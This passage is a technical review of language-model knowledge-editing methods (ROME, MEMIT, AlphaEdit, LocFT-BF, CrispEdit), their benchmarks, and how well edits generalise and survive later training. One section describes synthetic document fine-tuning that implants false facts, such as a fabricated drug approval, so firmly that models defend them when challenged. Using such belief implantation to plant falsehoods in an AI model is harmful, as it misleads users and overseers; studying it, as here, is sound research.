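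The repair prevents the model from collapsing, but it doesn't reliably change the facts that used to cause the collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested a similar repair, C-ROME, on these facts. C-ROME stores the new answer under the averaged key, but a plain prompt produces a very different key, so the edit often fails. Putting one of the random prefixes before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91.3% on Llama-2-7B, but people don't begin their questions with random phrases. Even with the prefix, generalisation was between 16.9% and 32.9%.

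### Limiting accumulated changes

Gupta and colleagues attribute both the slow decline and the breakdown to the edited layer's growing distance from its original weights. Training fitted the layers to one another, so once the edited layer has changed too much, the unedited layers can no longer use its output. The distance did grow steadily and then jump when the model broke down. The disabling edits are good evidence that a large jump is enough to break a model. The evidence that distance causes the slow decline is weaker, because each edit also adds interference with other facts.

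Later methods restrict the changes in different ways. AlphaEdit limits their direction, penalises their length and takes the keys of earlier edits into account. RECT applies only the individual weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights. When Yang and colleagues used RECT to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the model still collapsed. Efficacy was 0.5%, and the average score on five benchmarks of general capability fell from 57.3 to 14.9.

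Computing all the edits together avoids much of this problem. In their critique of specificity tests, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch on the same model, and efficacy was 96.8% for RECT and 97.4% for MEMIT. Their scoring was more lenient than a free-generation test, so the gap between 0.5% and 96.8% exaggerates the benefit of batching.

With a single batch of 2,000 zsRE edits, MEMIT reached 92.3% efficacy and AlphaEdit reached 90.8%. But on questions about other facts, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in only 46.0% of cases after MEMIT and 32.6% after AlphaEdit.

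### Depth-first and breadth-first training

Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning did badly in earlier tests because researchers trained on the facts in the wrong order. The usual editing programs train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning that it makes several passes through the whole set of facts.

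Suppose there are 1,000 facts and each needs 25 training steps. Depth-first and breadth-first training both take 25,000 steps and use every fact equally often. Depth-first training uses the first fact only in the first 25 steps, and the remaining 24,975 can overwrite it without any penalty. Breadth-first training spreads each fact's 25 steps across the whole run, so later steps can repair damage caused by training on other facts.

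The next table shows the effect of changing only the training order. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 zsRE facts and trained on one fact per step in both orders. Each cell gives the depth-first result, then the breadth-first result.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Capability | Capability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
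| Mistral-7B | FT-M | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FT-M | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | FT-L | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 15.0 → 23.5 | 57.3 |

To see what happened to the earlier edits, they split the 1,000 facts into five groups of 200 and measured FT-M's success on each. After depth-first training, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer for 51% of the first group and 96% of the last. After five breadth-first passes, it gave the new answer for 97% to 99% of every group. This is strong evidence that later edits had been overwriting earlier ones. AdaLoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves, improved even more, from 3.8% to 90.5%.

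FT-L stayed at zero in either order, as expected if its one-token loss is the cause. In a single breadth-first run, a limit measured from the original weights would cap the total movement of every weight, yet FT-L's capability score still fell to 23.5. That drop is hard to reconcile with a tight limit, so the limit may have been too loose or inactive. Constrained fine-tuning with a full-answer loss and breadth-first training could do much better than FT-L, but this experiment doesn't test it.

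Breadth-first training preserved the edits, but capability remained far below its original level on all three models and fell further on Mistral-7B. The second change was to average the gradient over a batch of facts before each step. Larger batches raised FT-M's capability above AdaLoRA's but slightly reduced its generalisation.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to less noisy gradients. A gradient from one fact partly reflects how that fact happens to be worded, and these effects tend to cancel out when the batch contains many facts. But larger batches also mean fewer steps. With 1,000 facts, a batch size of 32 takes 32 steps per pass instead of the 1,000 needed with a batch size of 1. Adam's step length depends little on the size of the gradient, so larger batches may work partly because taking fewer steps limits how far the weights move. A test that kept the number of steps the same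 could separate the two explanations.

### LocFT-BF with 3,000 edits and more

LocFT-BF trains breadth-first in batches, at a site chosen separately for each model. Yang and colleagues compared it with other editors on 3,000 facts and scored the answers by free generation. For every method, they added a marker to each target answer so that the model would learn to stop. This addresses the run-on answers that greatly lowered the scores of both FT-M and ROME in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The results below are for zsRE.

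| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | – | – | 57.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 26.23 | 23.30 | 25.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 64.50 | 40.57 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | LocFT-BF | 98.97 | 75.83 | 57.04 |
| Mistral-7B | None | – | – | 44.82 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 24.30 | 19.60 | 18.11 |
| Mistral-7B | AlphaEdit | 3.30 | 3.00 | 15.13 |
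| Mistral-7B | LocFT-BF | 98.93 | 49.57 | 42.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | – | 58.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 39.57 | 32.10 | 47.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 2.70 | 2.33 | 16.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LocFT-BF | 98.87 | 74.37 | 59.07 |

LocFT-BF leads by a wide margin on every model, and its capability scores remain close to those of the original models. AlphaEdit works fairly well on Llama-3-8B but breaks the other two models. Some of the difference may come from tuning. Yang and colleagues used zsRE to search for LocFT-BF's best site on these same models, but left AlphaEdit's official settings unchanged except for the batch size.

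LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.9 for MEMIT and 12.3 for AlphaEdit. These times presumably don't include the search for a site, which involved 160 training runs on Llama-3-8B alone.

LocFT-BF's weakest result was generalisation on CounterFact, where it scored 33.2% on Llama-3-8B, 39.5% on Mistral-7B and 11.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. The test prompts in this version put irrelevant text before the original prompt, which gives MEMIT and AlphaEdit an advantage because they train with random prefixes. When Yang and colleagues gave LocFT-BF five prefixed versions of each prompt, generalisation rose to 50.9%, 49.7% and 44.9%, ahead of MEMIT and AlphaEdit on all three models, although the edits still failed on about half of the test prompts. Efficacy and capability hardly changed. The improvement agrees with Gangadhar and Stratos's finding about prefixes.

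Yang and colleagues then raised the number of zsRE edits to 100,000 on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With LocFT-BF, efficacy stayed almost perfect and capability stayed close to its original level, although generalisation declined. They compared LocFT-BF with RLEdit, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, and UltraEdit, which computes them directly from the model's internal states. Models edited with either RLEdit or UltraEdit lost much of their capability beyond 20,000 edits.

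They also made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B. Efficacy was 99.8%, generalisation was 57.6%, and capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Larger models were as easy to edit but generalised less. With 1,000 edits, generalisation fell from 83.4% on the 7-billion-weight model to between 65% and 69% on the largest. They reused the smallest model's training site for the larger models instead of searching again, which may explain some of the decline.

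### The cost of revisiting every edit

Breadth-first training needs all the edits at once, whereas a sequential editing method can discard each fact after storing it. When new facts arrive over time, Yang and colleagues propose adding them to the earlier ones and fine-tuning on the whole set again. They say real edits seldom arrive strictly one by one, so they can be collected into batches.

At 0.27 seconds per edit, training on 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes. Retraining on all the changed facts each time one is added, up to 3,000, would take about 14 days in total, while retraining after every 100 would take about three and a half hours. The method is therefore practical for weekly updates but much less so for corrections that must take effect at once. The editor must also keep a list of every changed fact, which could be a problem if the edits concern private information.

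The comparison with MEMIT and AlphaEdit also gives LocFT-BF an advantage, because it can return to every fact, while an editor that processes facts in successive batches has to preserve old edits without revisiting them. Yang and colleagues reduced this imbalance by tuning the batch size for each method as far as their hardware allowed. But a direct test of the training method should also give MEMIT all 3,000 facts in one calculation and score it by free generation.

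### CrispEdit: choosing safer directions

*CrispEdit*, published in February 2026, returns to the idea that Zhu and colleagues tried and left unfinished, a limit based on curvature. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, also start with the problem in equation 2: learn the new facts while limiting the damage on a sample of other text. They replace the rise in loss on each example with

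$$D=\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\ell(f_{\theta_0}(x),y)-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0}(x),y)\cdot\left(f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\right)$$

where $f$ gives the model's scores for each possible token before it converts them to probabilities. $D$ is a Bregman divergence, the part of the change in loss that remains after subtracting the first-order part. For the usual loss, it equals the KL divergence between the original model's prediction and the edited model's. The constraint therefore protects the model's existing predictions, whether or not they are right.

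$D$ has no first-order term at the original weights, so the method doesn't have to assume, as Zhu and colleagues did, that the model starts at a minimum of the loss. For a small change $\Delta$, the average of $D$ is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta$$

where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a form of curvature.

The full matrix is far too large. For one down-projection matrix in GPT-2 XL, with 10.24 million weights, it would have about 100 trillion entries. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

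$$A=\mathbb E[kk^\top],\qquad S=\mathbb E[gg^\top]$$

Here $k$ is the key and $g$ is a gradient with respect to the layer's output. For the GPT-2 XL matrix, $A$ and $S$ together have about 43.5 million entries. $A$ measures how common each input direction is, as ROME's $C$ does. $S$ adds a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each output direction. When a weight change links an input direction to an output direction, its curvature is the product of the two directions' eigenvalues.

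Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 for a common input direction, 0.1 for a rare one, 10 for a sensitive output direction, and 0.001 for an insensitive one.

| Weight change | Curvature | Allowed if only rare inputs may change | Allowed if curvature must be below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common input, sensitive output | 100 | No | No |
| Common input, insensitive output | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Rare input, sensitive output | 1 | Yes | No |
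| Rare input, insensitive output | 0.0001 | Yes | Yes |

AlphaEdit follows the first rule, because it uses only inputs, and CrispEdit follows the second. Ikram and colleagues prove that any change to a layer that leaves all its sampled outputs untouched also has zero curvature, and they conclude that AlphaEdit solves a more restrictive version of their problem. The proof applies only to eigenvalues of exactly zero. In practice both methods use approximate cut-offs, so the changes one method permits need not include all those the other permits, as the two middle rows show.

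The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the original model on sample text from Wikipedia, and compute $A$, $S$ and their eigenvectors for each layer to be trained.
2. Rank the directions by curvature and forbid the steepest ones, up to a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total curvature.
3. Fine-tune on batches of new facts and, before each step, remove the forbidden directions from the gradient $Q$:

$$Q^{\text{proj}}=U_{\text{out}}\left((U_{\text{out}}^\top Q\,U_{\text{in}})\odot M\right)U_{\text{in}}^\top$$

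The columns of $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{out}}$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication of matching entries, and $M$ has a 1 for each permitted direction and a 0 for each forbidden one.

Unlike constrained fine-tuning, CrispEdit does not limit how far the weights can move, so a large enough change in low-curvature directions could still do damage. Its published algorithm also projects the gradient onto the permitted directions before Adam rescales it separately for each weight, so the final update can fall somewhat outside those directions.

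Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea on an image classifier small enough for them to compute the exact curvature. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing. Projections based on exact curvature gave the best balance between the old task and the new one, K-FAC came fairly close, and a projection based only on inputs did worse. This supports the explanation that Zhu and colleagues failed because they estimated the curvature too crudely, though the network was tiny and the task wasn't factual recall.

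### CrispEdit's results

For the main tests, Ikram and colleagues trained the down-projections of layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored the model's freely generated answers on 3,000 zsRE edits, once with an instruction before the question and once with the question alone. Capability in the table is the mean score on five benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K.

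| Method | Efficacy with instruction | Efficacy, question alone | Capability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 2.9 | 64.2 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19.5 | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 46.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| Fine-tuning without the projection | 46.8 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 5 min |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 | 64.1 | 22 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 63.8 | 4 min |

The comparison with unprojected fine-tuning is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the new constraint. The projection raised both efficacy and capability. Part of the gain in efficacy probably comes from the gain in capability, since a damaged model tends to repeat itself and the judge marks repetitive answers as wrong. With teacher forcing, both versions had 99.1% efficacy. Just 100 samples of Wikipedia text gave most of the benefit.

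CrispEdit's lead over the other methods is less secure. Ikram and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.7 for zsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets, and 0.7 gave the best zsRE efficacy in their results table. They ran the competing methods with EasyEdit's default settings. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, CrispEdit scored 71.2% on zsRE with the instruction and 48.0% without it, almost the same as AlphaEdit. It would still have preserved capability much better than AlphaEdit at that setting.

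AlphaEdit also did better than CrispEdit on some questions asked without an instruction. Its efficacy on CounterFact was 50.5%, against 38.4% for CrispEdit. On WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to facts in Wikipedia, it was 73.9%, against 28.4% for CrispEdit.

Ikram and colleagues say CrispEdit keeps the average loss of capability below 1%, and their Llama results roughly fit this. But most of the benchmark scores come from only 200 examples, so each has a standard error of about 3 points. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, making 3,000 zsRE edits with CrispEdit lowered the mean benchmark score from 54.2 to 47.5. LocFT-BF had a higher mean score after editing, 50.8, but lower efficacy.

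A sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, receives the facts in groups of 100. After each group, it adds the curvature of the new facts to the running totals for $A$ and $S$, which helps protect earlier edits without storing them. On zsRE, it had 71.1% efficacy with the instruction and 72.8% without it, and it took 44 minutes. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning scored 3.6% and 0.9%.

Ikram and colleagues present this result as a challenge to the view that depth-first training is unsuitable for sequential editing. It challenges that view only partly, because their method trains repeatedly on 100 facts at a time rather than on one. The result does show that an editor can keep many earlier edits without retraining on all of them.

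### Testing LocFT-BF elsewhere

*CrispEdit* also tests LocFT-BF independently and doesn't reproduce its near-perfect efficacy. For 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues reported 98.97%, while Ikram and colleagues found 69.5% with an instruction. The difference was larger at 10,000 edits, where Ikram and colleagues measured 53.5%, although Yang and colleagues had reported almost perfect efficacy at 100,000.

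Ikram and colleagues attribute the decline to training a single layer, which they think has too little capacity. But the earlier results with 100,000 edits also came from training a single layer, so differences in the training setup seem a more likely explanation. For example, if the second team didn't train the model to stop after the answer, repeated or extra text would lower its score. LocFT-BF's drop to 25.2% without the instruction would be consistent with this. Running both programs on the same facts would test the explanation.

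The second team confirmed that LocFT-BF preserves general capability on Llama-3-8B, even after 10,000 edits. After the same number of edits, AlphaEdit had 0.3% efficacy and scored zero on GSM8K's maths problems.

Yang and colleagues did not test neighbouring facts, even in their appendix. They consider the capability benchmarks a more rigorous check for unrelated damage, although those benchmarks can miss damage to neighbouring facts. Ikram and colleagues tested neighbouring facts, using teacher forcing, after 3,000 CounterFact edits.

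| Method | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9 | 89.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 94.3 | 69.1 |
| CrispEdit | 99.8 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning without the projection | 99.7 | 47.9 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.7 | 44.6 |

The unedited score suggests that this is CounterFact's usual comparison. If so, after LocFT-BF the model gave the edit's new object a higher probability than the correct answer on more than half of the neighbouring prompts. *KLOD* reported a similar loss, so two groups that did not develop LocFT-BF have found this weakness.

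CrispEdit did only somewhat better, even though it is designed to preserve existing behaviour. Its Wikipedia sample probably contains few of the neighbouring facts tested, and an average over ordinary text can stay almost the same while answers to a narrow group of questions change. AlphaEdit protected neighbouring facts best but lost far more general capability than CrispEdit or LocFT-BF in the same paper's zsRE tests.

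## Whether the model uses and keeps a changed fact

The tests so far check that the model gives the changed fact or that its other answers stay the same, but some other answers should change too. If the Space Needle is in Paris, then it is in France, visitors pay in euros, and someone who has just landed at Seattle's airport needs another flight to see it. Its height should stay the same. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the city but still gives directions through downtown Seattle, it has learned the new answer without applying it to a related question.

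Zhu and colleagues tested changed facts only by asking for them in different words, so their results can't show whether constrained fine-tuning has this problem. Two benchmarks from 2023, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, test for it directly.

### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that each depend on a chain of two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The dataset includes only chains for which GPT-J could recall every original fact when asked for it separately. Each chain has three versions of the question, and a model passes if it gets any one right.

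The table gives their results for GPT-J on 3,000 chains with up to four invented edits each. For the last column, the prompt contained worked examples that led the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Chain questions correct | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
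| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Failed edits explain only part of the drop. The unedited model could recall every fact in these chains and answered 40.5% of the questions. If edited facts were as usable as the original ones, ROME would have scored about 34% (0.846 × 40.5) and constrained fine-tuning about 11%. Both scored far lower.

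The 46.9% recall may reflect the combination of layer and limit more than constrained fine-tuning itself. Zhong and colleagues trained layer 21 with an L∞-style limit of 0.00005. In the ROME paper, training layer 0 with the same limit gave 99.6% efficacy on GPT-J, although the test was looser.

Written reasoning substantially raised ROME's score on two-step questions, to 37.3%, close to the unedited model's 39.5%. This is probably because a model that first writes "The Space Needle is in Paris" then only has to answer an ordinary question about Paris. The gap between the two was much larger on four-step questions, where ROME scored 7.7% and the unedited model 52.4%. It was also larger for chains with more edits, so some of the failure may come from making several ROME edits to one model. Constrained fine-tuning scored only 2.7% even on two-step questions.

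Zhong and colleagues also tested MeLLo, a method that doesn't change the weights. It keeps the new facts in a list, splits each question into simpler ones, and looks up the most similar fact at each step. It then prompts the model to check its tentative answer against that fact. On GPT-J, MeLLo scored 38.9%, about twice ROME's score.

On a second set of questions, about real changes between 2021 and 2023, MeLLo scored 85.9%. With written reasoning, ROME scored 11.3%, MEMIT 4.8% and constrained fine-tuning 0.2%.

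MeLLo's advantage depends on finding the right facts. When the list held the edits for all 3,000 chains at once, MeLLo's score on GPT-J fell to 14.2%, compared with 5.4% for MEMIT. With GPT-3.5, a stronger model, MeLLo's score fell from 52.1% to 30.9%, as the share of chains for which the search found every relevant fact fell from 88.1% to 59.7%.

### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of 4,000 edits with roughly 19 to 27 test questions each. The questions cover facts within two steps of the edit, including some that should stay the same. The next table gives example questions about the Space Needle for four of the six tests, along with the scores for GPT-2 XL.

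| Test | Example | Answer wanted | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Which country is the Space Needle in? | France | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Combination with a fact about the new object | What is the river in the Space Needle's city? | The Seine | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Combination with a fact that leads to the subject | Which city has the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Paris | 37.7 | 39.1 |
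| Other facts about the subject | When did the Space Needle open? | 1962, as before | 37.6 | 39.1 |

One of the other two tests checks whether the edit works when the subject is called by another name, which it usually did. The other checks whether adding an item to a list, such as a new sibling to a list of siblings, preserves the rest of the list.

These scores cover only edits that succeeded and only questions whose original answers the model knew. The last row shows that after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL lost more than 60% of its correct answers to test questions about other properties of the subject. This fits the earlier finding that ROME's use of a single key for each subject puts other facts about that subject at risk.

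Cohen and colleagues read 200 failed answers from LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of a changed fact's logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% for popular ones.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than ROME. Its average score over the three parts of the benchmark was 29 points higher on LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. Cohen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

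The 2023 scores come from models that are now old, and later work has only partly replaced those scores. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) uses MQuAKE to compare a new editor with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, but still on GPT-J, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) runs RippleEdits on newer models, including Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, but with only 100 edits. It also warns against comparing the scores, because each covers only the edits that succeeded, which ranged from 18 to 99. A method that succeeds on only 18 easy edits could therefore score higher than one that succeeds on nearly all 100.

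*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. The order could matter because ROME's formula stores the new location under the key at "Needle", and a question about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" doesn't contain that word. If the model identifies the tower only in layers above the edited one, the edit has no effect. The nearly equal scores in the second and third rows of the RippleEdits table suggest that late identification isn't the only difficulty.

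### Training on documents instead of sentences

A single false sentence also leaves its consequences unclear. For example, "The Space Needle is in Paris" could mean that someone moved it there or that it always stood there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) address this in *Believe It or Not* by starting from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.

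They then use synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then lists specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. The model to be edited trains on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents costs about \$80 per fact with Haiku 3.5, the model they mostly use.

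This training uses LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. LoRA restricts the rank of the change, but no norm bound limits how far the weights move. The results are therefore evidence about gradient training in general and don't show how well constrained fine-tuning would work.

Slocum and colleagues compared the method with prompting and AlphaEdit, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts and kept the most convincing one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model. They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds, one fact at a time.

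| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

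### How far the implanted facts reach

Three tests checked whether the model used a false fact when it wasn't asked about it directly. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F. In the first test, the model wrote code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. In the second, it answered a question about a consequence, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third, it roughly estimated a quantity such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers.

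Prompting and document training both did well on all three tests, except with egregious facts. AlphaEdit did poorly. It often implanted one part of the story or one consequence, but the parts didn't form a coherent account.

Prompting did much worse when the model had reason to doubt the fact. In one test, the instructions said that training had taught the model something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often returned to the true answer, while models trained on documents mostly kept the false one and sometimes defended it with details from the documents.

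Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it examine its knowledge critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model seldom changed its position partway through. In a separate test on models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models kept the implanted facts at least as well as smaller ones.

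The last group of tests used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Slocum and colleagues trained one on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. After prompting or document training, it usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, again except for egregious facts. Prompted facts passed this test even though the model often abandoned them when challenged, so passing is weak evidence that the model will keep a fact.

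A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted by training. The probe was also trained on implanted facts and had to recognise a false one it had not seen. It caught most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. But a probe can succeed by detecting something other than truth. For instance, the synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, and this may leave a detectable trace.

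### Facts that resist implantation

Egregiously false facts were the hardest to implant, and even when training seemed to work, whether the model treated the fact as true depended on the question. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A few thousand documents were often enough to implant events and subtle errors, but egregiously false facts needed a greater variety of documents. In one case, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the share of answers consistent with the false fact from 80% to 50%.

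Implantation worked better when the unedited model assigned a higher probability to the false answer, and this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. A Paris location for the Space Needle would presumably be among the harder facts to implant, since so much training text places the tower in Seattle.

The facts that were easiest to change provide the least evidence about the method. These were events that happened after the training data ended. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false version was that they hadn't happened, so the unedited model often favoured the false version already.

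### Why variety helps

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the text, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At one extreme, all the text paraphrased the original description. Training on these paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions about the fact, but much worse for practical tasks, consequences and estimates.

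This is probably the most useful comparison for judging fine-tuning. Both runs used gradient training and the same number of texts, so the difference must come mostly from what the texts contained. The result also suggests that success with rewordings doesn't guarantee that the model will use the fact elsewhere.

Single sentences repeat one link, from "Space Needle" to "Paris", while documents can add related details. A guidebook page might give the nearest Métro station, a news story might give the ticket price in euros, and an engineering article might compare the tower with the Eiffel Tower. The training loss covers each document's whole text, so the model learns to predict these details as well as the city. If the documents happened to state what a test later asked about, some of the apparent generalisation may be closer to recall.

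Other properties of the documents mattered less. Whether they attributed claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none made almost no difference. Documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the fact clearly, even if they looked artificial. Training on invented conversations worked as well as training on documents if the loss included the user's side of the conversation.

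The size of the permitted change doesn't seem to explain the difference from direct editing. LoRA normally used rank 64, but rank 1 also worked with ten passes through the documents instead of one. ROME's changes also have rank 1, although ROME changes only one matrix and LoRA usually changes many.

The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because its formula is designed for a short subject and a short object, and many claims in these descriptions don't have that form. Slocum and colleagues found that long phrases mixed unrelated information into the key, while short ones left out the context that connected the claims. Using more rewrites of each claim didn't help. These results are good evidence that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a story, but weaker evidence about its performance on simple triples. The low ROME and MEMIT scores on the 2023 benchmarks are more relevant to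 simple triples.

### The new fact in unrelated answers

Document training also made models bring up the new fact where it didn't belong. One false fact was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous approval. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned treatments like Relyvrio as an example of the field's complexity. Specificity tests for wrong answers could miss this, since an answer can be reasonable apart from the out-of-place example.

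The likely cause is that almost every training document discusses the same fact, so a tendency to raise the subject lowers the loss. Slocum and colleagues reduced this tendency by adding the ordinary web pages and by putting the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document, without training the model to predict the tag. The model could then learn to discuss the fact only when it saw the tag. These steps removed much of the problem and did little harm elsewhere, but the trained models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

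Penalising changes in the model's predictions on web text also helped, though less than the tag. Using fewer documents helped too, but weakened the implanted fact. The fixes compared changed the documents or the loss, and none limited how far the weights could move, so it remains unclear whether a norm constraint would help.

### Whether edits survive later training

Developers often train a model further after editing it, for example to follow instructions or do a particular job. "Believe It or Not" challenged implanted facts in conversation, which left the weights unchanged, so it doesn't show whether those facts would survive further training. Two other studies tested this for other kinds of edits.

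In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then trained them on unrelated data. The table shows what percentage of 1,000 zsRE edits worked, before and after training on commonsense questions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Model | Method | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
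| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Later training usually removed many edits, but the number varied widely. Training all the weights left MEMIT's edits intact on GPT-2 XL but removed most of them on Llama-2. On GPT-J, the same training reduced the share of MEMIT's edits that worked from 99.1% to 98.7%.

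AlphaEdit generally lost more than MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit stores facts in directions that other text seldom uses, where later training can overwrite them without raising its own loss. But the gradient for a down-projection matrix is built from the keys of the training text, so if those keys hardly use a direction, the gradient hardly changes the weights there. Adam's rescaling of the gradient weakens this objection.

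Training may instead change earlier layers, which would change the key that the edited layer receives for the subject. The stored answer would remain, but the model would no longer retrieve it. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training all layers, which fits this second explanation better.

These figures don't show whether edits are more fragile than other facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts from pretraining in GPT-2 XL. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, plain fine-tuning of one layer, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. They then trained the edited models on web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions.

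About 80% of the pretrained facts remained after editing, and later training hardly changed that figure. Edited facts were generally less durable. After training on web text, reviews and instructions, edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived least often, so those made by one-layer fine-tuning lasted better. After training on other CounterFact facts, ROME edits survived most often. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties an edit to the format of the prompt, which this training data shared. They also ran ROME at layer 6 instead of its usual layer 18, which may have affected its results.

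Freezing part of the network protected the edits. When Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 and later trained only the layers above layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. This also fits the idea that edits fail when training changes the layers that produce or use the key. Freezing is of limited use to someone who releases an edited model, though, because whoever trains it next decides which layers to freeze.

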